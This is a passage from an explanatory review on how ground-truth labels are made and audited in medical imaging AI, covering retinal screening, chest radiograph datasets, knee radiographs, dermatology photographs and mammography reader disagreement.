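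Raghu and colleagues argue that the best way to predict how much doctors will disagree is to train a model on the disagreement itself, rather than train it to predict their grades and then calculate how spread out its predictions are. Their reason is that doctors may know things about the patient that the photograph does not show. Suppose that a certain appearance leads every doctor to say "mild" if the patient has one medical history and "moderate" if the patient has another, and that the two histories are equally common. The doctors never disagree about any one patient. A model trained to predict grades from the photograph alone will give each grade a probability of 50%, which wrongly suggests substantial disagreement, while a model trained on disagreement will correctly predict none.

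The direct method had an AUC of 0.78, so it ranked a disputed photograph above an undisputed one 78% of the time. The best version of the indirect method scored 0.77, so the practical advantage was small. The models did better on a separate set of photographs with adjudicated grades. The direct method predicted whether the doctors' majority grade would differ from the adjudicated grade with an AUC of 0.81, and whether the two would differ on referral with an AUC of 0.86. Its ranking of these photographs by how far individual grades strayed from the adjudicated grade was about as accurate as a ranking based on five doctors' grades.

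These scores are good enough to decide which photographs a panel should check first, but not to let it skip the rest. The models learned from photographs on which doctors differed, so they may not recognise a mistake that every doctor makes. Disagreement about a photograph also doesn't mean the eye is diseased. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs that were both graded "none" after adjudication. Every doctor had graded one of them "none", but doctors' grades for the other varied widely.

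### Reference standards for current systems

Recent tests of retinal AI still use very different reference standards. In the largest, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in London. Their reference was the final National Health Service grade, which they describe as "not an absolute ground truth". A more senior grader checks the images if the first grader sees any retinopathy, but only 10% of those the first grader considers clear get a second look, so most of the "none" labels depend on one person's reading.

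All eight systems found at least 95% of the proliferative cases. For milder retinopathy with signs of disease at the macula, sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%, and Rudnicka and colleagues think inconsistent human grading probably contributed to this range. But every system was scored against the same labels, and the most sensitive one also flagged 61% of the visits with no retinopathy, while one of the least sensitive flagged 4%. Much of the range probably reflects how readily each company had set its system to flag disease.

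Smaller studies have fewer checks on their labels. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) tested an Italian system, and one ophthalmologist set every label. The labels did not cover macular oedema, because the photographs could not show it reliably. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), from Liberia, two optometrists graded the photographs and a senior retina specialist settled their disagreements. Nobody reviewed the photographs the optometrists agreed on.

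An earlier Thai study of Google's system, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), had a more serious version of this problem. If the model and the local grader gave an unadjudicated photograph the same severity grade, the researchers used that grade as the reference. The model's grades therefore helped determine the reference they were scored against, and any mistake the model shared with the grader counted as correct for both.

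Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India. Brant and colleagues checked it on 4,537 of them, with three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 adjudicating each photograph, and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative disease. A large pool makes it harder for one persuasive person to shape all the labels. However, the researchers left out photographs on which the three could not agree, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* (2023) similarly excluded any eye that received three different grades from three graders, and Mihai and Groza's proposed labelling method discards images with too little agreement. A model tested only on photographs that experts agree on will usually score better than it would in a clinic, where every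 patient needs an answer.

The choice of grading criteria can affect a model's score even more than the choice of graders. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025), a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a Dutch test of IDx-DR in which three retina specialists graded patients by two sets of criteria. The system's sensitivity for referable disease was 91% by the European criteria and 68% by the international five-grade scale. The patients and the system's answers were the same both times, so the 23-percentage-point difference came entirely from which patients each set of criteria counted as referable.

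## Public radiograph datasets: what experts find when they check the labels

Most of the labels in Google's retinal studies came from people who had looked at the photographs. In the largest public collections of chest radiographs, the labels came from software that searched for diseases in the reports radiologists had already written for the patients' doctors. This was cheaper because nobody had to look at the images again.

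Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the datasets used in much of the research on AI for chest radiographs. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health, CheXpert has 224,316 from Stanford Hospital, and MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 from a hospital in Boston. A label in any of them can be wrong because the radiologist misread the image or because the software extracted the wrong label from the radiologist's report.

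### How software turns a report into labels

A radiology report usually has a "Findings" section, which describes the image, and an "Impression", which gives the radiologist's conclusions. CheXpert's labelling software works in three stages, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*. It first searches the Impression for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then uses the grammar of the sentence to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, with positive as the default. Finally, it combines the mentions into one label for each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia. An observation that the report does not mention gets a blank label, which developers typically treat as negative.

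MIMIC-CXR's labels come from the same software, and ChestX-ray14's from a similar program. Rafferty and Rajan show how the software can fail. A patient with a history of lymphoma had a fever and was given a chest film to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found no sign of it and wrote, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." Consolidation is lung tissue whose air spaces have filled with fluid or pus. The software labelled the image "pneumonia", probably because the "no" belongs grammatically to "consolidation", so the software failed to connect it with "pneumonia" and defaulted to a positive label.

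Mistakes like this are unlikely to be random. Radiologists often mention pneumonia because a doctor has asked about it, so the films that wrongly receive the label tend to be clear films from patients with a cough or a fever. *ChexFract* (2025) reports that the software also often misses clearly described fractures because the radiologist used a synonym or a complicated phrase.

Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, ran this software and a newer program, CheXbert, on the same MIMIC-CXR reports. The programs disagreed about pneumonia in 17.7% of reports and about an enlarged heart in 39.1%. These rates probably exaggerate the problem. For pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), the programs disagreed on about 100,000 reports, but the older one found the condition in only about 10,000. Most of those disagreements are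 probably about whether a report ruled out a pneumothorax or never mentioned it, a distinction that makes no difference if developers treat both as negative.

The positive labels are more informative. The older program labelled 16,556 studies as pneumonia, and CheXbert agreed on 8,054 of them, or 49%. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), CheXbert agreed on 96%. A developer who switched from the older program to CheXbert would therefore lose about half of the pneumonia cases but few of the effusion cases.

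### The Edinburgh audit

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each set had 20 images for each of six labels. The radiologists said whether they agreed with the label and, if not, suggested another. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed.

| Dataset label | MIMIC-CXR, first radiologist | MIMIC-CXR, second radiologist | CheXpert, first radiologist | CheXpert, second radiologist |
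| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each dataset. The audit gave every type of label equal weight, although some are much more common than others, so these results don't show that more than 40% of all the labels are wrong. Agreement rises to 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR and to 55% and 57% for CheXpert if the results are weighted by the mix of labels in a larger selection of images that Rafferty and Rajan prepared to train models. These are rough estimates, because the percentage for each type of label is based on only 20 images.

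The lung cancer results may also understate the accuracy of the datasets' labels. The software has no label for lung cancer, so Rafferty and Rajan used its "lung lesion" label, on a radiologist's advice. A lesion can be harmless, so an auditor could reject "lung cancer" even if the "lung lesion" label was right. Without the lung cancer row, the four overall figures are still low, at 59%, 65%, 52% and 52%.

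### Why the auditors and the labels disagreed

When auditors disagree with a label, the software may have misread the report, or the auditors may have judged the film differently from the radiologist who wrote the report. The radiologist may also have known something the auditors did not, such as the patient's symptoms or what an earlier film showed.

To separate these causes, Rafferty and Rajan checked the original report whenever at least one auditor had rejected a label. In CheXpert, the report supported the auditor's correction in 64 of 70 cases and the dataset's label in 5. In MIMIC-CXR, it supported the correction in 61 cases and the label in 8. (The published MIMIC-CXR counts add up to 74 for 71 images, but this makes little difference.) In most of these cases, the report's author and the auditor agreed, and the software had recorded something else. If the report authors had often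 relied on information that the auditors lacked, many more reports would have supported the labels.

The two auditors also disagreed with each other, giving different verdicts on 24 of the MIMIC-CXR images and 23 of the CheXpert images, about a fifth of each set. In 40 of these 47 cases, one auditor accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the disease. Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to poor image quality, since public datasets usually contain reduced copies of the original films. That may be part of the reason, but Garland's readers disagreed in much the same way over full-size films. Going by the published counts, both auditors rejected about 35% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and 41% of the CheXpert labels, and one reader's habits can't explain those shared rejections.

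The audit was better at finding false labels than missing ones, because the software had labelled the images in five of its six groups as abnormal. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, could look for both. On 500 CheXpert studies, they compared the majority vote of five radiologists who saw only the image with the labels of a radiologist, instead of software, who saw only the report's Impression. The average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain reports. Much of the disagreement between images and reports would therefore remain even if software read every report as well as a radiologist does.

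Another radiologist then reviewed the disagreements. In 101 studies, the panel saw an enlarged heart that the report reader had marked as absent. Intensive care patients often have a series of films, and radiologists do not mention an enlarged heart each time unless something important has changed. In 49 studies, the report reader marked fluid in the lungs but the panel did not see it. The radiologists who wrote those reports had often compared the film with an earlier one and written that the fluid had decreased or nearly cleared. The remaining fluid was too faint for the panel to call abnormal.

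Other disagreements came from the instructions. The report reader had to mark only the most specific finding, so a report of an enlarged heart did not also count as an enlarged central chest. The image readers marked every finding separately. This difference probably explains most of the 223 studies in which the panel marked an enlarged central chest and the report reader did not, and in those studies they may have agreed about the patient.

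Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, found a similar gap in 650 studies from Cambridge. Two radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the images. A senior colleague settled their disagreements about the images. For four common findings, kappa between the two radiologists was 0.80 to 0.94 on the reports but only 0.15 to 0.67 on the images.

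Labels from reports are more consistent, but that does not show they are better. Two people who read the same sentence are both relying on one radiologist's opinion, so their agreement shows only that the sentence is clear. For consolidation, the two report readers had a kappa of 0.94 with each other but only about 0.22 with the settled image labels. Of 148 reports that mentioned consolidation, 93 belonged to images without a positive label for it.

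The senior radiologist thought many of these differences arose because the image readers did not know the patient's history. The report's author can use the history to decide whether a cloudy area is infection, fluid or blood, while someone with only the image may record an "opacity". Report labels may therefore be closer to the patient's true condition, and image labels closer to what a model could learn from the film alone.

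The labels for a single report can depend on which section is read. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the Findings and Impression sections separately in a set of MIMIC-CXR reports. The average kappa between the two sections' labels was 0.31, although the same radiologist had written both sections of each report.

The choice of labels also affects which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked models by AUC, first against image labels and then against report labels. For pleural effusion, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.96. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the correlation was only about 0.21 among models trained on images and reports together and then on labels. That group included several of the best performers, so a developer could choose a different model depending on which labels were available.

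Report labels seem to work much better when the only question is whether a film is normal. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020) used ChestX-ray14 for this purpose in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*. On 1,344 films, about half of them normal, the labels that software had extracted from the reports matched the majority vote of three radiologists 97% of the time. Recognising that a film is abnormal is easier than deciding whether the abnormality is pneumonia, consolidation or atelectasis.

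### When radiologists label the test images

The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner audited two public datasets several years before the Edinburgh team. She recommended that developers train on the large dataset but test on a smaller one that experts have labelled by looking at the images (Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*). CheXpert has such a test set, the 500 studies that Jain and colleagues used. Its labels avoid errors from misread reports, but they still depend on who labels the images.

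In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine (2023) had labels from eight radiologists for the 500 images in the CheXpert test set. The official labels are the majority vote of five of them. Eight radiologists can form 56 different panels of five, and Abdalla and Fine calculated what the labels would have been with different panels. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019) reports agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but low agreement for pneumonia and consolidation. A model's score on pneumonia or consolidation therefore depends partly on which radiologists were on the panel.

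The agreement on devices is impressive because just over half of the images show a device. Two people guessing at that rate would agree only about half the time, so agreement of 90% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. The agreement on pneumothorax may be less impressive, because fewer than 50 of the 500 images have one and high agreement is easier to reach on a rare finding. Pneumonia and consolidation are just as rare in this set, which should have inflated agreement on them too, so their low figures point to serious disagreement.

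Abdalla and Fine did not re-examine the images, so they could not tell which radiologists were right. Re-examining an image can show whether a tube is visible, but it might not settle whether a patient has pneumonia. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from a cough, a fever and blood tests, which do not appear on a radiograph.

Radiologists also differ in how willing they are to name a cause. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, had six Danish radiologists label 100 chest films without clinical information. The two most experienced marked an infection-related shadow on 13 to 30 films, while the two novices did so on at most 2. The novices instead marked 31 to 51 films with "decreased translucency", which means only that part of the lung looks whiter than it should. The experienced radiologists never used that label.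 All of them may have noticed many of the same shadows, but a model trained on the novices' labels would have far fewer examples of infection to learn from than one trained on the experienced radiologists' labels.

### Labelling with language models

Language models can read reports more flexibly than fixed rules can, and developers now use them to correct old labels or create new ones. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 reports from a public collection of chest CT scans for 18 possible abnormalities. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4's label in 72.

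The remaining 3.6% amounts to nearly 16,000 labels. If the 97 reviewed cases are typical, replacing the old label with GPT-5.4's in every disagreement would correct nearly 12,000 labels and introduce about 4,000 errors. The labels would clearly match the reports better, but this would not fix errors in the reports themselves. If a radiologist missed a tumour, a language model that reads the report perfectly will still record that there is no tumour.

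Comparing several language models does not fully solve the problem either. *Med-AR* (2026) compares seven as labellers of chest reports without expert labels to check them against, and acknowledges that mistakes the models share can go unnoticed. A model's mistakes can also spread to programs trained on its labels. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), researchers used a language model's labels, after some corrections, to train a smaller program that extracts 76 findings.

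Jain and colleagues tried to make labels taken from reports agree better with the images. They labeled the films with a model that reads X-rays, then trained a language model to predict those labels from the reports. The result, VisualCheXbert, matched the panel's image labels better than a radiologist who read the same reports. It could learn that a report of fluid in the lungs usually goes with a visible opacity, even if the report does not mention one. But its labels also reflect the first model's mistakes. If a developer uses them to both train and test a new image model, that model may be marked correct for repeating those mistakes.

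### Students, knees and an AI assistant

The same problem can arise when people label images with a model's help. If the dataset's labels omit a disease and the model has learned to miss it too, people will be marked correct when they accept the model's advice and wrong when they notice the disease, so the model will seem more helpful than it is.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the measured benefit of AI help depends on the reference standard. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to judge whether 50 knee radiographs showed osteoarthritis. Doctors grade these images from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on bony spurs and joint narrowing. In the public dataset's labels, 25 of the knees were grade 0, which the study counted as healthy, and 25 were grades 2 to 4, which it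 counted as diseased. The researchers left out knees labelled grade 1, which they counted as doubtful.

Each student judged all 50 images twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI help and once without, in random order. In the AI session, the students gave their own answer before seeing the model's answer, its confidence and a map of the image areas that had influenced that answer. They could then change their own. The model was trained on other images with labels from the same dataset. The researchers chose the 50 images so that the model would be right on exactly 35, because a near-perfect assistant would have given the students little reason to doubt it.

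The students matched the public labels 60.4% of the time without help and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had a new panel grade the images without seeing the public labels, the model's answers or the students' answers. The panel called 23 of the 50 images doubtful. On the other 27, the students were right 78.4% of the time without help and 80.8% with it, a gain that was not significant in the main analysis.

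The benefit may have disappeared because the labels were better or because the two results cover different images. The next table gives the odds ratio for a correct answer, where a value above 1 means the students did better with help. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05.

| Labels used for scoring | Images | Odds ratio | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public labels | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
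| Public labels | The 27 that the panel could classify | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Public labels | The 23 that the panel called doubtful | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Panel's labels | The 27 that the panel could classify | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel's labels, with doubtful counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel's labels, with doubtful counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the same 27 images, the public labels and the panel's labels give almost the same odds ratio, and neither result is significant. The main analysis lost its significant result because it excluded the 23 doubtful images, where the students had gained most when scored against the public labels.

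The last two rows test the labels better because they include all 50 images, and the benefit is no longer significant in either. The model's accuracy cannot explain this, because the model was right on 35 images both by the public labels and when the doubtful knees counted as healthy. The 23 doubtful knees are probably a mix of healthy and diseased, so the students' gain could lie outside the range between the results in those two rows.

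The result for the 27 images does not rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the original estimate of 1.23. Two other tests found a small but significant benefit. One compared each student's answers just before and just after seeing the model's advice. Judged by the panel's labels, 61 answers changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

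Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for these images, because 21 of the 27 knees are diseased. A student who called every knee diseased would be right 77.8% of the time, almost as often as the students were without help. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. It rose from 76.4% to 81.0%, about as much as overall accuracy did. However, specificity was measured on only six healthy knees, so balanced accuracy is imprecise too.

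### A rival standard for the knees

The new panel consisted of one qualified radiologist and two residents. Before they discussed the images, their kappa was only 0.18 on the five-grade scale, and 0.38 when the researchers reduced the grades to two categories. Their grades were within one step of each other 84% of the time, but one step can change whether an image counts as healthy or diseased when a doubtful grade lies between the two. The panel then settled its disagreements by discussion, without a fixed rule, and sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received the same three initial grades.

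The panel moved five knees from healthy to diseased and none the other way. The public labels may miss disease, or the panel may have had a lower threshold, since it also gave higher grades on average. Its 23 doubtful grades (grade 1) do not prove that 23 public labels were wrong. The researchers had left out every knee with a public grade of 1, so any knee the panel gave that grade counted as a change. Even if all the public grades were right, a panel that was often off by one step would have moved many knees to grade 1.

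Baltay and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which set of labels is closer to the truth. Their study shows that replacing one set of expert labels with another can change a conclusion about AI assistance. Some other results changed too. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the public labels, but the association reversed and was not significant when they were scored against the panel's labels. The researchers drew no conclusion about personality from this.

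The researchers did not find the shared errors they had worried about. The model matched the public label on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 82% of the other 22. If it had mainly learned the dataset's mistakes, it should have matched the public labels at least as often on the disputed images as on the others. The panel relabeled five knees from healthy to diseased, and the model had classified three of them as diseased, despite being trained on the dataset's labels. But the researchers had chosen the images so that the set contained eight cases the model missed and seven false alarms, so it cannot show whether the model usually shares the dataset's errors. Finding out would require a random sample of knees and a more reliable panel.

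## Skin photographs: scoring a model against an uncertain diagnosis

Baltay and colleagues scored their students against more than one set of knee labels. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues at Google had already taken this idea much further with photographs of skin conditions. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023, revised 2025), they scored diagnostic models against 1,000 sets of labels, each plausible given what dermatologists had written about the photographs.

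The dataset has 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to three photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. At least three dermatologists then listed the conditions that might explain each case and rated their confidence in each condition. Dermatologists use confidence ratings differently, so the researchers used them only to rank the conditions on each list, allowing ties. A model has to choose among 419 conditions.

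Nobody knows for certain what most of these patients had. The companion paper, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), explains that finding out would generally require invasive and expensive tests. Even a biopsy might not give a certain diagnosis, because pathologists often disagree about skin samples.

### How ranked lists become one label

Earlier researchers had used a points system to turn the lists into a single label. A condition gets 1 point for first place on a dermatologist's list, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and tied conditions share the points for their place. The condition with the most points becomes the label. The table shows this scoring for one growth that six dermatologists assessed.

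| Dermatologist | Ranked list | Points for haemangioma | Points for melanoma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Pyogenic granuloma, then haemangioma, then melanoma | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Second | Angiokeratoma, then atypical mole | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Haemangioma, then a tie between mole, melanoma and bruising | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | A tie between haemangioma, melanoma and skin tag | 0.33 | 0.33 |
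| Fifth | Melanoma | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sixth | Haemangioma, then melanoma, then mole | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 2.83 | 2.33 |

The label is haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma. The label also depends on some dermatologists giving out more points than others. A dermatologist who ranks three conditions gives out 1.83 points, while the fifth dermatologist, who named only melanoma, gave out 1. If every dermatologist gave out the same total, the label would be melanoma, by 1.90 points to 1.82.

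Stutz and colleagues show the three most likely diagnoses that each of two models gave for this growth. Both models included haemangioma, so both count as correct under the fixed label. Only one included melanoma, the most dangerous possibility on the dermatologists' lists.

### Annotation uncertainty and inherent uncertainty

Stutz and colleagues distinguish two reasons a label may be uncertain. Annotation uncertainty comes from having too few readers, or unreliable ones, and better labelling can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty remains because the photograph does not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. If 1,000 careful dermatologists split 60 to 40 between two conditions, we would know expert opinion very accurately but still not know what the patient had.

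The method replaces the single label with a probability for each condition. Labels from only a few readers are not enough to determine these probabilities exactly, so the method produces many possible sets of them. An even split between conditions within one set reflects inherent uncertainty, and differences between the sets reflect annotation uncertainty.

In a hypothetical case, three dermatologists consider eczema and psoriasis. The first lists only eczema, the second ranks eczema above psoriasis, and the third ranks psoriasis above eczema. Eczema gets 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 points and psoriasis gets 0 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, so their shares are 62.5% and 37.5%. The usual procedure would label the case "eczema" and discard the support for psoriasis.

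The simpler of the paper's two statistical models instead draws random pairs of shares centred on 62.5% and 37.5%. The draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard formula for generating shares that add up to 100%. The researchers choose a reliability setting that controls how far the draws spread. At a setting of 8, the three lists count as much as eight independent opinions, five for eczema and three for psoriasis.

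| Reliability setting | Equivalent opinions, eczema to psoriasis | Range of eczema's share in 95% of draws | Draws in which eczema comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 5 to 3 | 29% to 90% | 77% |
| 16 | 10 to 6 | 38% to 84% | 85% |
| 32 | 20 to 12 | 45% to 78% | 93% |
| Unlimited | | 62.5% only | 100% |

The last column shows what Stutz and colleagues call the case's annotation certainty. With unlimited trust in the readers, this certainty reaches 100% and the method gives the same label as the points system.

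### From uncertain labels to a range of scores

To score a model, the researchers make one draw for every case, treat the condition with the largest share as the label, and count how often the model is right. Then they repeat this with new draws. The average result is the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy, and the spread of the results shows how much the score depends on uncertain labels. For a model that gives one or more answers per case,

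uncertainty-adjusted accuracy = average over all cases of P(the top condition is among the model's answers)

Suppose a test has 100 photographs, of which 80 are undisputed and 20 are like the eczema case at a reliability setting of 8. A model is right on 76 of the undisputed cases and answers "eczema" on all 20 disputed ones. Its accuracy against fixed labels is 96%. In the draws, eczema comes first in about 15.5 of the 20 disputed cases on average, so the adjusted accuracy is 91.5%. Nearly all the accuracies from individual draws fall between 88% and 95%.

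A second model does equally well on the undisputed cases but answers "psoriasis" on the other 20. It scores 76% against fixed labels and 80.5% after the adjustment. The gap between the models shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11 because scoring against fixed labels exaggerated how wrong the second model's "psoriasis" answers were.

### Results on 1,939 cases

Stutz and colleagues tested four models on 1,939 cases kept out of training. At a medium reliability setting, the top diagnosis was uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases. They counted a model as correct if the top diagnosis was among its three most likely ones. This accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst of the 1,000 draws. Scores against the fixed labels were typically higher than the adjusted scores.

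A difference of 4 points is not large. For a model that is right 80% of the time, sampling error on 1,939 cases alone gives a 95% confidence interval about 3.6 points wide. The 4 points are also the full range of 1,000 draws, so an interval covering 95% of the draws would be narrower. But the 4 points are for one reliability setting, and changing the setting also changed the scores considerably.

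Judging the models on more than the first diagnosis made a bigger difference. When a model's three diagnoses had to match the three most probable conditions exactly, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the models changed. An exact match is hard to achieve with 419 conditions, especially since the dermatologists' own second and third choices were uncertain. However, accuracy fell by more than certainty did, so the models were probably poor at choosing the lower-ranked conditions. If patients see the whole list, an irrelevant second or third diagnosis could alarm them. The researchers had selected the final version of each model by how often its three answers included the fixed label, which did little to favor versions that got the other two right.

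Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level. Developers often report accuracy separately for high-risk cases, which they identify by the fixed label. A test on those cases would probably leave out the growth in the first table because its label is haemangioma. Cases labelled high-risk had fewer readers on average than low-risk ones, even though their readers suggested a wider variety of conditions.

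### Would more readers settle it?

Two dermatologists discussed some of the least certain cases with the researchers. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to readers' mistakes. The exercise was small and informal, and the dermatologists may have been reluctant to call a colleague's reading a mistake.

The researchers found another sign of inherent uncertainty in at least 250 cases, where raising the reliability setting barely increased certainty. But this can also happen when there are too few readers. If three dermatologists each name a different condition, the conditions tie however much weight the lists receive, and a fourth reader might break the tie.

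*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* offers some independent evidence from dermatoscopic images, which are close-ups taken through a lit magnifier. Dermatologists agreed with the label barely more than chance would predict on images that AI models consistently misclassified (kappa 0.08, compared with 0.61 on ordinary images). Their agreement with each other fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. So the difficult images may be inherently ambiguous, but some may also look so much like the wrong condition that dermatologists make the same mistake, and some of the labels may be wrong.

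### The cost of a better score

Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability setting has no correct value. They recommend reporting results across several settings, which prevents a developer from choosing a high one to make the labels look certain. The same setting applies to every dermatologist, so it cannot account for some being more reliable than others.

The choice of statistical model also matters. The researchers' second model, Plackett–Luce, assumes that each dermatologist builds a list by picking conditions one at a time, and that more probable conditions tend to be picked earlier. The researchers then use the lists to infer the probabilities. The two statistical models mostly agreed about which cases were uncertain, with a correlation of 0.9, but they could differ on individual cases. For the growth in the first table, the diagnostic model that left out melanoma was right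 in 70% of draws under Plackett–Luce and 52% under the simpler method.

The researchers raise reliability under Plackett–Luce by counting each dermatologist's list several times. The medium setting is therefore equivalent to having more dermatologists than there were, and counting each list once would have made more cases uncertain.

Neither statistical model can detect a mistake that all the readers share, and neither can a soft label. The adjusted accuracy also accounts mainly for annotation uncertainty. In the eczema example, if many more dermatologists read the photograph and split in the same proportions, eczema would come first in almost every draw and "psoriasis" would count as almost entirely wrong, even though the photograph would be just as ambiguous.

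The method also needs several separate lists per case, which public datasets do not always provide in a usable form. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used a public collection of photographs that patients had taken. Three dermatologists had labelled 716 of the cases, and all three considered the photographs good enough to grade in 318. The researchers had to reconstruct which dermatologist had given which diagnoses, and they used only 78 cases. The dermatologists had suggested more diagnoses for those 78, and with lower confidence, than for the 240 excluded cases, so the test was harder than it would have been with all 318.

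Google DeepMind's *Evaluation and calibration with uncertain ground truth* provides the ranked lists and model predictions for 1,947 cases from its own dataset, but not the photographs. Other researchers can therefore recalculate the scores with different assumptions but cannot ask new dermatologists to look at the cases.

A range is also harder to use than a single score. A hospital that requires 90% accuracy could not tell whether a model that scores between 88% and 95% meets its requirement. Comparing two models is easier, even if their ranges overlap, because researchers can score both on the same draw. If the models give the same answer in most disputed cases, their scores will rise and fall together, and the difference between them will vary less than either score.

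### Alternatives and later uses

Lionetti and colleagues used a simpler alternative, soft labels, on other medical images. If six of ten readers call an image positive, it counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one in the AUC calculation. This needs no random draws and gives one score. The ranking of the models was also more stable than with ordinary scores when the researchers resampled the readers' labels. But a share of 60% counts the same whether it comes from 10 readers or 1,000, so the method preserves inherent uncertainty and ignores annotation uncertainty. It also mainly suits yes-or-no questions.

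Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that studies like Stutz's demonstrate the problem without explaining why it occurs. They suggest grouping cases by how much the experts agreed and reporting a score for each group. They tried this on the CheXpert test images using F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. When all five labelling radiologists agreed about whether a film showed a medical device, other radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 and four general-purpose AI models had about 0.76. When the labels split three to two, the other radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72 and the models' stayed at about 0.76. An overall score would have hidden much of the radiologists' advantage on the clear films.

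These results are easier to act on than a range, because a model that fails on undisputed cases clearly needs work. But with three readers, a yes-or-no question has only two levels of agreement, unanimous or two to one.

Stutz and colleagues' companion paper uses the same draws to decide how many diagnoses a model should list. In conformal prediction, a developer sets the length of the lists so that they contain the label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the developer uses fixed labels, that probability is guaranteed only for those labels. Google DeepMind reports that lists based on fixed labels covered the dermatologists' diagnoses less often than intended, and that using labels from the draws raised coverage to the intended level.

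*The problem with the ‘truth’* proposes uncertain labels for endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Scans, surgical reports and tissue samples from the same patient often support different conclusions. The paper suggests recording that conflict as a probability of disease, so the label would reflect disagreements between tests as well as between readers.

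## Screening mammograms: labels from biopsy and follow-up

Breast screening programmes take mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms, and a reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Some of the women are diagnosed with cancer over the next few years. Researchers can score the original readings against these diagnoses rather than against other readings, even where the readers disagreed or all made the same mistake.

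### How much mammogram readers vary

Joann Elmore studied disagreement among radiologists two decades before leading the breast biopsy study. In a study she and colleagues published in 1994, 10 radiologists each read the same 150 mammograms without knowing the diagnoses. Twenty-seven came from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer, and 123 from women who still had no sign of it after three years. The typical weighted kappa between two radiologists was 0.47. Individual radiologists recommended immediate further tests for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer and for 11% to 65% of the women without it.

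In 3% of comparisons between two radiologists, one advised routine follow-up and the other a biopsy. But 10 radiologists make 45 pairs, and for 25% of the women at least one pair disagreed this much.

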